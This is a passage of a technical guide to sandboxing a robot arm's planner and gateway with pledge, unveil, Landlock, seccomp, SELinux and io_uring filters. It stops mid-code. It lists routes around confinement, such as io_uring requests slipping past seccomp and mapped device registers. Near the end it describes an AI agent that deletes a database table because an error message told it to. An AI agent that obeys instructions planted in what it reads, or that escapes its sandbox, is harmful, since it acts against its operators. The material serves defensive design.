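The rpath promise allows a process to read any file its account can read. A program can limit itself to particular files with unveil, which OpenBSD added in version 6.4. According to OpenBSD's *unveil*, the first call hides the whole file system except one path, and later calls can reveal more. Each call gives a path and up to four permissions: r for reading, w for writing, x for executing, and c for creating and removing.

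A program should lock the list when it is complete, either by calling unveil with two null arguments or by calling pledge without the "unveil" promise. From then on, opening a hidden path fails as if the file did not exist.

For directories, the most specific rule applies, so a program can reveal /dev and hide one serial port inside it. Unveil tracks a file by name, so the rule still applies if someone deletes and recreates the file. It tracks a directory as an object, so a planner that deletes and recreates its scratch directory would lose access to it. OpenBSD suggests revealing directories rather than single files, partly because programs behave badly when files disappear.

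### Pledge calls for the robot arm

OpenBSD has no equivalent of Linux's CAN sockets, so an OpenBSD version of the example machine would reach the brake through a second serial adapter. The planner could start like this, with error checks left out except for the restriction itself:

```
closefrom(3);                     /* close inherited descriptors */
load_model("/opt/planner/model.bin");
int images = open("/var/run/camera/images", O_RDONLY);
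int gate = connect_to("/var/run/armgate/request.sock");

if (pledge("stdio", NULL) == -1)
    err(1, "pledge");

plan(images, gate);               /* first untrusted input */
```

The closefrom call closes every descriptor except 0, 1 and 2 (standard input, output and error). The start-up script should connect those three to /dev/null. After the pledge call, the planner can compute, read images and send requests. It needs no unveil rules because it cannot open files.

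The planner connects to the gateway before it calls pledge so that it does not need the unix promise. That promise would let it connect to a socket at any path, even without permission to read or write files. It could then connect to a vendor's diagnostic service that has its own socket and might also be able to move the arm.

The gateway needs more:

```
int arm = open("/dev/cuaU0", O_RDWR | O_CLOEXEC);
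int brake = open("/dev/cuaU1", O_RDWR | O_CLOEXEC);
set_speed(arm, 115200);           /* uses ioctl */
set_speed(brake, 115200);
int requests = listen_at("/var/run/armgate/request.sock");

if (unveil("/", "") == -1 ||
    pledge("stdio unix", NULL) == -1)
    err(1, "restricting the gateway");

serve(requests, arm, brake);      /* first untrusted input */
```

The gateway keeps the unix promise because it must accept new connections, for example after the planner restarts. The unveil call hides every path, so the gateway cannot use that promise to connect to other services. It sets the speed of both lines early, so it does not need the tty promise.

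If someone unplugs the arm's adapter, this gateway cannot reopen the port. It could if it kept the rpath, wpath and tty promises and unveiled that one device file, but it is simpler for the gateway to exit and for a start-up script to run it again. Restarting also repeats the three steps in the right order.

### Landlock's rulesets

Landlock has been part of Linux since version 5.13. It is a security module like SELinux, but any process can use it without special rights, and it only adds to the restrictions already in force. A program uses three system calls to create a ruleset, add a rule to it, and apply the ruleset to itself.

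The ruleset lists the rights it handles. Landlock denies every right on the list unless a rule allows it, and does not restrict rights missing from the list. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that this prevents a kernel update from making an existing sandbox stricter and breaking the program. However, a program gains nothing from a new kind of restriction until its developer adds the corresponding right to the list. Landlock therefore follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults only for the rights the developer knew about.

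A Linux planner that still needs to read its own data files could use this ruleset, after opening its other files and connections:

```
struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = {
    .handled_access_fs =
        LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_FILE    | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_DIR |
        LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_WRITE_FILE   | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_TRUNCATE |
        LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_RESOLVE_UNIX | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_IOCTL_DEV |
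        LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_CHAR    | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_EXECUTE,
    .handled_access_net =
        LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_CONNECT_TCP | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_CONNECT_SEND_UDP |
        LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_BIND_TCP    | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_NET_BIND_UDP,
    .scoped =
        LANDLOCK_SCOPE_SIGNAL | LANDLOCK_SCOPE_ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET,
};
int rules = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0);

struct landlock_path_beneath_attr data = {
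    .allowed_access =
        LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_FILE | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_DIR,
    .parent_fd = open("/opt/planner", O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
};

if (rules < 0 || data.parent_fd < 0 ||
    landlock_add_rule(rules, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &data, 0) ||
    landlock_restrict_self(rules, LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_TSYNC |
                                  LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_NO_NEW_PRIVS))
    exit(1);
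```

The three landlock functions are short wrappers around the system calls. The only rule allows reading below /opt/planner. All other handled file access fails, as do TCP and UDP connections. To keep the example short, the list of handled rights omits deleting files and creating anything except character devices. A real planner should handle those too. The code exits if the kernel does not support the ruleset, although Salaün recommends that general-use programs continue with whatever the kernel supports.

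A Landlock rule for a directory applies to everything below it, and no other rule in the same ruleset can make an exception. If the planner needed /dev/null and its developer allowed all of /dev, the ruleset would also allow access to the arm's port. The developer should allow only /dev/null.

### Layers and open descriptors

A process can apply several Landlock rulesets, and each becomes a layer. Access succeeds only if every layer, the mode bits and any other security modules all allow it. Child processes inherit the layers, which stay in force when a process starts another program. No process can remove a layer, and each process can have at most 16.

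A restricted process also cannot use ptrace, the debugging interface, on a process outside its own sandbox. The planner therefore can't use it to read or change the gateway's memory, even if both run under the same account.

Landlock does not restrict files that a process opened before it applied the ruleset. The three steps depend on this, since the planner keeps using the images and gateway connection it already has open. A serial port left open by a start-up script also stays usable, so the developer has to close inherited descriptors before applying the ruleset, as closefrom does in the OpenBSD planner. The permission to send ioctl commands to a device is likewise set when a process opens the device, and it stays with the descriptor even if the process passes that descriptor to another process.

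### What each version of Landlock added

Programs can ask the kernel for its Landlock interface version. The kernel documentation of October 2026 describes version 12.

| Version | Linux | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Rules for reading, writing, executing, creating and removing files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Rules for moving and linking files between directories, which version 1 always denied |
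| 3 | 6.2 | Rules for truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Rules for TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Rules for ioctl commands on device files |
| 6 | 6.12 | Limits on signals and abstract Unix sockets |
| 7 | 6.15 | Control over the logging of denied access |
| 8 | 7.0 | Restriction of all threads in a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Rules for Unix sockets that have a path |
| 10 | 7.2 | Rules for UDP ports |
| 11 | 7.3 | A flag that sets no_new_privs in the same call |
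| 12 | Probably 7.4 | Rules for capabilities and namespaces |

Several of these additions block ways of reaching the arm. Before version 6, a planner running under the gateway's account could kill the gateway with a signal. Before version 8, a ruleset applied only to the calling thread and its later children, so a worker thread started earlier kept its full rights. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*, compares the change with the seccomp flag TSYNC, which solves the same problem for filters. Before version 9, a planner without any file access could still connect to the diagnostic service's socket by its path if the mode bits allowed it.

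A process needs no capability to create a user namespace but gains every capability inside it, which exposes more kernel code to attack. Version 12 lets a ruleset block new namespaces and the use of capabilities, however the process obtained them. The two restrictions work best together, because either one alone leaves part of this route to attack open.

Robot builders may have to wait for Linux 7.4. It reached its first release candidate on 1 November 2026 and is likely to become the year's long-term support release, according to *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements, AMD Ryzen Zen 6 Preparations* (Larabel, 2026). Many existing controllers run much older kernels.

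Landlock leaves two gaps on the example machine. Its network rules cover only TCP and UDP, so a planner restricted by Landlock alone can still open a CAN socket and release the brake. Blocking that socket requires a seccomp filter or a network namespace. Landlock also can't restrict chmod, the call that changes mode bits. If the planner runs under the account that owns the serial port, Landlock can stop it from opening the port but not from giving every other account access, which is another reason for root to own the port.

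### Comparison with seccomp and administrators' policies

| | Who writes the rule | Who can weaken it | How fine it is | What breaks when the program changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pledge and unveil | The program's developer | Nobody during the run, but unveil never carries over to a newly started program, and pledge does so only if execpromises is set | About three dozen groups of operations, and paths | The kernel kills the program if new code needs another promise; hidden files appear to be missing |
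| Landlock | The developer, or whoever writes the launcher | Nobody during the run | File hierarchies, TCP and UDP ports, capabilities, namespaces | New code that needs an unlisted file or port gets an error |
| Seccomp | The developer, or an administrator through systemd | Nobody during the run | Call numbers and the arguments in registers | A library update can be enough to break the program |
| SELinux or AppArmor | The administrator or distribution | Anyone who can load a new policy | SELinux covers individual types, classes and permissions; AppArmor covers paths | The program gets errors until someone updates the policy |

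A developer who writes the rules knows what the program needs and can update the rules in the same edit as the code. If a new version of the planner reads a second configuration file, its developer can add a Landlock rule for that file. An administrator who maintains an SELinux policy for the planner may learn of the change only when the planner fails. But the developer doesn't know which other devices are on the machine, and may leave in a pledge promise that an administrator would have refused.

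Pledge and Landlock also depend less than seccomp on the details of the C library. Landlock checks the act of opening a file, so a change like glibc's switch from open to openat does not affect it. OpenBSD's developers maintain the kernel and the C library together, so they can update a promise when the library changes. OpenBSD's *pledge*, an earlier edition of the manual page, says they chose the groups of system calls by studying how a large number of programs use the library.

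This does not protect programs from changes to pledge itself. The earlier edition included a promise called tmppath, for temporary files. OpenBSD has since removed it, and a pledge call that names it now fails with an error. A planner that ignored the error would keep running with all its rights. Programs can instead reveal /tmp with unveil and request the ordinary file promises.

For the planner, pledge is the easiest to get right because one word replaces a page of seccomp filter code. But the example machine runs Linux, which doesn't have pledge, so its planner should combine Landlock with a seccomp filter. Landlock can distinguish the arm's port from a text file, which seccomp can't do, but the planner still needs the filter to block CAN sockets because Landlock can't block them.

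### Can a program be trusted to confine itself?

One objection is that an untrusted program cannot be relied on to restrict itself. If the planner's code is hostile or someone has altered it, it can leave out the call. A careless developer can cause the same problem by putting the call after the first image arrives.

The objection is weaker if the planner's code is sound and the danger comes from its input. An engineer can review the few lines of start-up code, and no later image or instruction can undo the restriction. The objection applies fully if the planner runs untrusted code during start-up, as when a Python planner loads a model file in the pickle format.

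In that case a trusted launcher can apply the restriction and then start the planner. On Linux, the standard tool setpriv can do this from a start-up script:

```
setpriv --no-new-privs \
    --landlock-access fs \
    --landlock-rule path-beneath:execute,read-file,read-dir:/usr \
    --landlock-rule path-beneath:read-file,read-dir:/opt/planner \
    --landlock-rule path-beneath:read-file:/run/camera/images \
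    /usr/local/bin/planner
```

The planner lacks access to the arm's port from its first instruction, so code in the model file cannot open the port either. Sakkinen wrote Landstrip, a launcher for AI coding agents that uses Landlock for files and some network rules, and a seccomp-based helper process for bind and connect calls. Sakkinen recommends such a tool mainly for protecting files in the user's home directory, and advises also running the agent in a container to protect the rest of the system.

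A launcher has to allow everything the program needs during start-up, which is more than it needs afterwards, so the planner should add its own stricter layer once it has loaded the model. If that layer is never applied, the launcher's restrictions still hold. By default, Landlock logs denials only for the program that created the sandbox, so the launcher should also use the flag that turns on logging for programs started later.

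Restricting a program from its launcher works less well on OpenBSD. The launcher can set execpromises, but the new program starts without any unveil rules. If the planner needs rpath to load its model, it can read every file its account can read until it restricts itself. The launcher can still leave out wpath, which stops the planner from opening the arm's port for writing. OpenBSD's developers designed unveil for programs that restrict themselves, and the project calls removing parts of the file system from arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept".

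A launcher also restricts only the programs started through it. A technician who types `python3 planner.py` bypasses it, and a diagnostic tool installed later may have no launcher and make no call to Landlock. Premise 1 requires that no process other than the gateway can open an executor. For these programs, meeting that requirement still depends on the administrator's mode bits, namespaces and SELinux policy.

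## ioctl commands, passed descriptors and shared memory

Most of the rules described so far apply when a process opens a file or makes a particular system call. A process can also command an executor through a device it uses for another purpose, a descriptor that another process opened, or memory it shares with a device, the gateway or the kernel. Rules about opening files do not cover all of these routes, so the administrator has to close them separately.

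### One system call for thousands of commands

A program passes ioctl a descriptor, a command number and usually the address of a structure with further details. Linux drivers define thousands of these commands, and permission to use ioctl on a device normally covers all the device's commands.

Suppose the camera that supplies the planner's images sits on a motorised mount. Linux presents the camera as /dev/video0, and a separate capture process reads images from it. That process needs ioctl to set the image size and start the stream, but other ioctl commands on the same file turn the mount. The capture process can therefore move part of the robot, which breaks premise 1, that no process other than the gateway can open an executor. Mode bits and the device controller cannot prevent this, because they control access to the whole file, which the capture process needs.

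SELinux can limit a domain to particular commands with an allowxperm rule:

```
allow camera_t camera_device_t:chr_file
    { getattr open read write ioctl map };
allowxperm camera_t camera_device_t:chr_file ioctl
    { 0x5600 0x5605 0x5608 0x5609 0x560f 0x5611-0x5613 };
```

The listed commands identify the camera, set the image format, manage image buffers, and start and stop the stream. SELinux denies 0x561c and 0x5648, the commands that turn the mount, because they are not on the list. Without an allowxperm rule, the ioctl permission in the first rule would cover every command.

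An allow list is safer than a ban here because the two commands do the same job, and banning one would leave the other available. Some cameras also accept a manufacturer's own commands through a separate ioctl number. The gateway can run the mount if its domain is allowed to use the two commands.

### TIOCSTI

The best-known dangerous ioctl command is TIOCSTI, which inserts a byte into a terminal's input queue, according to Linux man-pages' *TIOCSTI(2const)* (2025). A program reading the terminal cannot distinguish this byte from a typed one.

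If a technician starts the planner from a terminal, the planner and the technician's shell share that terminal. Text that the planner inserts into the terminal's input could reach the shell as the technician's next command. The shell may have rights that the planner lacks, such as permission to restart services, so inserting text this way breaks premise 3, that no second route produces the same effect. Rules for the arm's port do not prevent this, because the planner never uses the port.

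An article described abuse of TIOCSTI on Linux as early as 1997, according to the timeline in isopenbsdsecu.re's *TIOCSTI hardening*, which also dates Android's allow list for terminal commands to June 2015. Kralevich (2017) wrote in *TIOCSTI not going away* that Android 8.0 dropped TIOCSTI and several other terminal commands. In June 2017, after removing all uses of TIOCSTI from the base system, OpenBSD's developers changed the command to do nothing and return an error.

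Linux restricted TIOCSTI later, when Cook (2022), in *tty*, added a build option and a setting, dev.tty.legacy_tiocsti, that turn the command off. Earlier attempts had stalled in discussions about a security module that could filter any ioctl command. Cook called that "hugely over-engineered", since attackers were abusing only TIOCSTI in this way. His argument is reasonable for terminals, but the camera mount shows why a robot controller may need the general filter as well.

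Cook's patch left TIOCSTI on by default, so the administrator should check the setting and change it to 0. Even then, a planner with CAP_SYS_ADMIN may be able to use the command. According to the kernel's later help text, quoted in a patch for the firewall distribution IPFire, TIOCSTI stays available to processes with that capability to support programs like BRLTTY, which drives braille displays.

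Giving the planner no shared terminal is more reliable. Cook's patch shows that a process without CAP_SYS_ADMIN can use TIOCSTI only on its controlling terminal, normally the one it started from. A planner that systemd starts as a service has no controlling terminal. Avoiding a shared terminal also protects against TIOCLINUX, which Salaün lists as another way to control processes on the same terminal. For older systems, he recommends closing inherited terminal descriptors or reopening them without the right to use ioctl.

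### Three ways to restrict ioctl

SELinux, Landlock and seccomp can each restrict ioctl, with different limits:

| Control | Can it distinguish devices? | Can it distinguish commands? | Does it cover descriptors already open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux allowxperm rule | Yes, by label | Yes, by the lower 16 bits of the number | Yes |
| Landlock device right | Yes, by path | No | No |
| Seccomp test on the number | No | Yes | Yes |

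AppArmor has no rules for individual ioctl commands, so a machine that uses it needs one of the others.

Landlock's ioctl right covers all commands that device drivers implement. A few general commands work without it, such as those that set the close-on-exec flag or make a descriptor non-blocking. Landlock cannot stop the capture process from turning the mount, because that process needs the same right to start the stream. Salaün calls this support coarse-grained and advises granting the right only on files where it is needed.

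The right is more useful for the gateway, which needs ioctl to set the serial line's speed but may not need it afterwards. The gateway can open the port, set the speed, apply a ruleset that allows reading and writing the port but not ioctl, open the port again, and close the first descriptor. It can then send movements but can no longer reset the arm's controller by changing a control signal. If an emergency stop has to discard queued movements, the gateway still needs ioctl, and an SELinux rule that allows only the necessary commands is better.

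A seccomp filter can compare the ioctl command number because the program passes it in a register. The filter receives only the descriptor's number, not the device it refers to, so a command allowed for one device is allowed on every device the process has open. Different drivers can also use the same command number for different operations. An allow list works well for the capture process because it has only one device open.

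A filter that instead bans a command, such as TIOCSTI, should compare only the lower 32 bits of the register, as with a ban on CAN sockets.

None of the three controls checks the contents of the structure that an ioctl command points to. For example, a process allowed to set the speed of a serial line can also set it to zero, which lowers the control signal that resets some controller boards. A cable without the wire for that signal would prevent these resets.

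### A planner that needs a graphics processor

Many models are too slow without a graphics processor (GPU), and GPU libraries need ioctl, so the planner's filter has to allow it. Limiting ioctl to a list of permitted commands may not help much. NVIDIA's driver, for example, uses a few general commands for many operations and reads the specific operation from a structure in memory. GPU libraries also commonly map part of the device into the process and submit work by writing there, without a system call for each piece of work.

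If the planner uses the GPU directly, it has to be restricted by rules that distinguish between devices. Its seccomp filter allows ioctl, while SELinux or Landlock permits the call only on the GPU's device files. The planner must not hold a descriptor for the arm, because the seccomp filter would allow ioctl on it too.

The planner can keep its strict filter if the model runs in a separate inference process that exchanges plain data with it over a local socket. For an AMD GPU, the inference service could have this configuration:

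```
[Service]
User=infer
DevicePolicy=closed
DeviceAllow=/dev/kfd rw
DeviceAllow=/dev/dri/renderD128 rw
PrivateNetwork=yes
RestrictAddressFamilies=AF_UNIX
```

The file renderD128 gives access to computation, while the related file card0 also gives control of the display. The mode bits on the gateway's socket should exclude the infer account so that only the planner can send requests.

An intruder who takes over the inference process cannot then send any requests directly to the gateway. But they can still choose the model's output, which the planner may turn into a permitted request, so the gateway has to check movements as strictly as before.

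The separation also does not protect the kernel from a flaw in the GPU driver, because both processes run on the same kernel. Putting the GPU in a second computer would protect it. For most robot arms, a separate process still seems worth the small delay because it keeps large GPU libraries out of the process that communicates with the gateway.

### Descriptors a process did not open

Mode bits, a private /dev and the device controller all take effect when a process opens a device. A process that inherits or receives an open descriptor skips those checks, which violates premise 2 (no other process can obtain or keep an open handle).

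Inherited descriptors are mainly a problem with start-up scripts and launchers, since systemd closes its own descriptors before it starts a service. A script that tests the arm should run as a separate ExecStartPre= command, which finishes before the planner starts and passes no descriptors to it.

SELinux and AppArmor provide a second defence. When a process starts a new program and changes domain, SELinux checks each inherited descriptor and, if the new domain may not use it, replaces it with a null file. If a script leaves the serial port open and the planner enters planner_t, the planner cannot use the port. If the technician types `python3 planner.py` and the domain does not change, SELinux does not recheck the descriptors.

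A process can also attach a descriptor to a message on a Unix socket. The kernel gives the receiver a new descriptor for the same open file, which keeps working after the sender closes its own. The available checks differ:

| Control | Starting a new program | Receiving a descriptor over a socket |
|---|---|---|
| Mode bits, private /dev, device controller | No check | No check |
| Seccomp | No check | Can only block the receiving call |
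| SELinux | Check if the process changes domain | Check against the receiver's domain |
| AppArmor | Check if the process enters a different profile | Check against the receiver's profile |
| Landlock | No check | No check |

If SELinux refuses a descriptor, the receiver still gets the message's text. The BPF LSM program for the arm's port needs a second program on the hook for received files.

The example SELinux policy already stops other domains from reading or writing the arm's port through a descriptor they receive. It does not cover the motors' enable pin. When the gateway reserves a GPIO pin, the kernel returns a new descriptor for that pin, which has no device file and therefore no label from the administrator's list. A more general rule covers it:

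```
neverallow planner_t armgate_t:fd use;
```

SELinux checks this permission whenever a process uses a descriptor that another domain opened. The rule makes the compiler reject any policy that lets the planner use one of the gateway's descriptors, whatever the descriptor refers to. A rule covering every domain except armgate_t would be stronger, but it may conflict with a distribution's unconfined domains.

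The planner can also avoid receiving descriptors. Its short seccomp filter doesn't allow recvmsg, but a larger planner may have a library that needs this call. On Linux 6.16 or later, such a planner can turn off SO_PASSRIGHTS on its socket, which refuses descriptors but still lets ordinary messages through. Its filter should then block setsockopt so that an intruder can't turn the option back on.

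The Linux system call pidfd_getfd can also copy a descriptor out of another process if the caller has permission to debug that process. Running the planner and the gateway under separate accounts normally prevents this, as does blocking the call in the planner's seccomp filter. Debugging tools that run as root remain a risk, so they do not belong on the robot during normal operation.

### Device memory mapped into a process

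A process that has mapped a device's registers can control the device without making system calls that a seccomp filter or security module could check. Changing the device file's permissions or closing the descriptor used to create the mapping does not remove it.

On a Raspberry Pi, for example, /dev/gpiomem gives access to the registers that control the GPIO pins. A process that has mapped these registers can switch the arm's enable pin even while the gateway has reserved that pin through /dev/gpiochip0, because the reservation applies only to requests that go through the driver. This breaks premise 3. If the process keeps the mapping after an administrator tightens the rules, this also breaks premise 2.

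The administrator has to prevent the mapping from being created:

```
KERNEL=="gpiomem*", GROUP="root", MODE="0600"
```

The gateway does not need an exception, since it can use the pin through /dev/gpiochip0. SELinux has a separate map permission. The neverallow rules for the arm already include it, and a type for /dev/gpiomem needs the same rule. The planner's seccomp filter already blocks such mappings.

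After changing any of these rules, the administrator has to stop every process that might already have a mapping. A process loses its mappings when it starts running a new program, but a child process that continues to run its parent's program keeps the parent's shared mappings. For example, a Python program that maps the registers and then creates a planner as a worker process would give the planner the mapping too.

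### Checking a copy of the planner's request

A planner may send long movements as a list of points. To save time, a developer might put this list in memory that the planner and the gateway share. The planner can then change a speed after the gateway has checked and accepted it, but before the gateway sends it to the arm. If that happens, the arm receives a command that the gateway never approved, which violates premise 4, that no request can lead the gateway to issue a forbidden command.

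Kernel access rules cannot detect this because both processes have permission to use the memory. The gateway should follow the advice that the Linux kernel documentation gives seccomp supervisors, and copy the data before checking it:

```
static struct trajectory copy;       /* the gateway's private memory */

memcpy(&copy, shared, sizeof(copy)); /* copy a fixed size */

if (copy.count > MAX_POINTS)
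    return REJECT;
for (uint32_t i = 0; i < copy.count; i++)
    if (!within_limits(&copy.points[i]))
        return REJECT;

return send_to_arm(&copy);           /* send what was checked */
```

The copy has a fixed size because the planner could otherwise change the count between the length check and the copy. The planner may also write during the copy, leaving a mixture of old and new points, so the gateway should check the distance between neighbouring points as well as each point. The developer also has to make sure the compiler doesn't remove the copy as redundant, which would make the gateway read the shared memory again.

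A list of 1,000 points, with a position and speed for each of six joints, takes 96,000 bytes if each value uses eight bytes. A modern processor can copy that in well under a millisecond, so shared memory offers little benefit. Sending the list through the socket, where the kernel makes the copy, is simpler.

For much larger data, the planner can use a memory file and seal it before giving the gateway a descriptor. A write seal prevents further writes, and the kernel will not apply it while a writable shared mapping exists. The weaker F_SEAL_FUTURE_WRITE is not enough because it leaves existing mappings writable. The gateway must confirm that the file also has a seal against shrinking, since reading a part the planner has removed would crash the gateway.

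Shared memory that carries commands the gateway has already checked also needs protection. Many robots use a separate real-time process to send a command every millisecond, and the gateway may pass checked movements to it through a file in /dev/shm. If another process can write to that file, it can command the arm without the gateway, which breaks premise 3. PrivateDevices= does not prevent this because the service's new /dev still includes the host's /dev/shm. The file should belong to the gateway's group, and `TemporaryFileSystem=/dev/shm` can give the planner its own empty directory. Because the real-time process holds the port, its code also has to be small and reviewed.

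### Requests queued through io_uring

With io_uring, a process and the kernel share two queues in memory, known together as a ring. The process writes requests, such as to open a file or send data, to one queue, and the kernel writes results to the other. A single system call can submit many requests. In one mode, a kernel thread checks the request queue for new entries, so the process can submit requests without making a system call.

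Seccomp filters cannot check these requests individually. A filter receives the arguments of the call that submits the queue, but it cannot read the requests themselves, which are in memory. If a planner's filter blocks openat and socket but allows io_uring, the planner can still request both operations through io_uring. Premise 1 then fails if the filter was the only control protecting an executor. Mode bits, SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock still apply, because the kernel makes its usual checks when it carries out each request.

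Until 2026, software that relied on system call filters, such as Docker, could do little about io_uring except disable it entirely (Axboe, 2026, *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions*). Disabling it is still the best choice for the planner, whose allow list already does this by leaving out io_uring_setup.

An administrator can also disable io_uring for the whole machine with the kernel.io_uring_disabled setting, which Rizzo introduced in *io_uring*. The default of 0 lets every process create rings, 1 restricts this to privileged processes and members of a chosen group, and 2 prevents it for everyone. According to the documentation in the Linux kernel mailing list's *io_uring* patch, processes can keep using rings they already have, so the setting should take effect at start-up, before the robot's services run.

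Some programs need io_uring for speed, and Linux has been able to restrict individual rings since version 5.10. According to *io_uring_register(2)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, a program creates the ring in a disabled state, registers a list of permitted operations once, and then enables the ring. Garzarella designed these restrictions so that a program could give the ring to untrusted code, which cannot remove them (*io_uring*). But they apply only to that ring and do not stop the untrusted code from creating another one.

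Rings can also hold open files and credentials. If a process registers a file with a ring and then closes its own descriptor, the ring keeps the file open. A planner that closes inherited descriptors must therefore close any ring too. A process can also register its credentials so that other users of the ring can make requests with them. The gateway should never share a ring with the planner, because the planner might then act with the gateway's rights.

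Linux 7.0 added io_uring restrictions that apply to every ring a process later creates and that its children inherit. *io_uring cBPF filter support* (Axboe, 2026) describes small BPF programs that can allow or deny an operation based on its details. They run after the kernel has copied those details into its own memory, so another thread cannot change the details after the check. A filter can therefore read the flags of an openat2 request, which seccomp cannot do. A program that only needs to permit or deny whole operations can use an inherited list without BPF (Axboe, *io_uring*).

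According to liburing's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, a filter for socket requests receives the address family, so it can block CAN sockets. A filter for requests to open files receives the flags and mode but not the path, so it cannot distinguish the arm's port from a text file. Adding a filter does not affect existing rings, and operations without a filter remain allowed unless the program sets a flag to deny them.

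Suppose the logger uses io_uring to write large amounts of bus traffic to disk. It could allow only write requests like this:

```
struct sock_filter allow[] = {
    BPF_STMT(BPF_RET | BPF_K, 1),
};
struct io_uring_bpf writes_only = {
    .cmd_type = IO_URING_BPF_CMD_FILTER,
    .filter = {
        .opcode     = IORING_OP_WRITE,
        .flags      = IO_URING_BPF_FILTER_DENY_REST,
        .filter_len = 1,
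        .filter_ptr = (unsigned long) allow,
    },
};

if (prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0) != 0 ||
    io_uring_register_bpf_filter_task(&writes_only) != 0)
    exit(1);
```

The logger can no longer open files or create sockets through a new ring. But a write request can use any descriptor the logger holds, including its CAN socket, and the filter does not receive the descriptor. Preventing the logger from releasing the brake still requires either the SELinux rule against writing to CAN sockets or the one-way copy of frames through vxcan.

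## The gateway process in AI agent systems

Kernel rules can make the gateway the only process that commands the robot arm, but they do not check which commands the gateway sends. Premise 4, that no request can lead the gateway to issue a forbidden command, therefore depends on the gateway's own code. Some systems published in 2026 place a similar process between an AI agent and the files, programs and networks it uses. Others let the agent run commands and confine each command.

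### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a Fortran compiler from a system directory called SYSX and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in SYSX, so the operating system let it write to any file in that directory. One user chose the company's billing file, (SYSX)BILL, to receive the debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

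The operating system applied its rules correctly. The compiler had both the permissions of the user who ran it and its own permission to write in SYSX, and it used its own permission on the user's behalf without distinguishing between the two. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

A gateway that forwards every request is also a confused deputy. The planner still cannot open the arm's port, but it can send the arm any command through the gateway.

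Hardy's subtitle, "or why capabilities might have been invented", suggests capabilities as a remedy. A capability in this older sense, unrelated to Linux flags such as CAP_MKNOD, is a reference that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. An open file descriptor works this way. If users had been required to open the debugging file themselves and pass the descriptor to the compiler, a user who tried to open the billing file instead would have failed for lack of permission.

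The same idea helps with requests that involve files. To give the gateway new calibration data, the planner should send the data rather than a file path, because the gateway would open the path with its own rights. The idea does not help with the arm, because the planner has no right to the arm to hand over. The gateway has to command the arm with its own authority, so it needs rules about which requests to accept.

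The planner can also be a confused deputy for the person who started it. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, describes an agent with write access to a database that reads an error message recommending the deletion of a table and follows the advice. The credentials are valid and the access rules permit the deletion, but the instruction came from whoever wrote the message. A request is therefore not safe merely because a trusted user started the planner.

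### What the gateway has to check

The gateway needs to know which process is sending it requests. On a Unix socket, the kernel records the account of the process that connected, and the gateway can look it up:

```
struct ucred peer;
socklen_t len = sizeof(peer);

if (getsockopt(client, SOL_SOCKET, SO_PEERCRED, &peer, &len) != 0 ||
    peer.uid != planner_uid) {
    close(client);
    return;
}
```

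An unprivileged planner cannot falsify the SO_PEERCRED record. If other programs run under the planner's account, the gateway can identify the planner by its SELinux label, planner_t, which the related option SO_PEERSEC returns. The record also includes a process number, but Linux can reuse that number after the process exits. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a Linux monitor for AI agents, therefore also checks a pidfd, a descriptor that refers to one particular process.

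Unlike Unix sockets, TCP connections carry no kernel record of the connecting process. OpenParallax's *Process Model*, which documents an agent system with its own gateway, describes a substitute in which the gateway gives each agent process a random 128-bit token in an environment variable, and the agent must present it when it connects. However, a process can normally use /proc to read the environment variables of other processes under the same account. Separate accounts and a Unix socket are safer where the design allows them.

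The request format for the arm's gateway should have no message type for anything the planner does not need, and no field for raw bytes that the gateway copies to the port. Every message can have the same length and contain only whole numbers, which leaves very little parsing code to get wrong. Whole numbers also exclude the floating-point value "not a number", which would pass a check that refuses speeds above the limit, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false.

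Some limits are fixed, such as the range of each joint. Others depend on the arm's state, much as OpenSSH's monitor accepts a password only at the right stage of a login. A movement that is safe when the arm is still may be unsafe during another movement. The gateway must get this state from sources the planner cannot alter. If it relied on the planner to report whether anyone was standing near the arm, an attacker who had compromised the planner could report an empty room. A laser scanner connected directly to the gateway avoids this, provided the scanner's device file has the same protection as the arm's.

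The gateway should also log each decision, including refusals, because a run of refused requests may be the first sign that something has gone wrong with the planner. For the brake, an investigator can compare this log with the logger's record of the CAN bus. If the bus carried a frame that is missing from the gateway's log, another process or device may have sent it.

OpenParallax's *Process Isolation* describes a log in which each entry's hash covers the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry breaks the chain after it. The hashes use no secret key, so a process that can write to the file could alter an entry and recalculate the rest. Denying the agent access to the file is therefore the main protection. Sending a copy of the latest hash to another machine would make such tampering easier to detect.

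### One request to move the arm

The gateway could handle a movement with code like this:

```
struct move_request {
    uint32_t type;      /* MOVE_JOINT is the only value */
    uint32_t joint;     /* 0 to 5 */
    int32_t  target;    /* thousandths of a degree */
    int32_t  speed;     /* thousandths of a degree per second */
};

int handle_request(int client, struct arm *arm)
{
    struct move_request r;
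    ssize_t n = recv(client, &r, sizeof(r), MSG_TRUNC);

    /* Format */
    if (n != (ssize_t) sizeof(r) ||
        r.type != MOVE_JOINT || r.joint >= JOINTS)
        return reject(client, "format");

    /* Fixed limits */
    const struct limit *lim = &limits[r.joint];
    if (r.target < lim->min || r.target > lim->max ||
        r.speed < 1 || r.speed > lim->speed)
        return reject(client, "limit");

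    /* State, from the gateway's own sensors */
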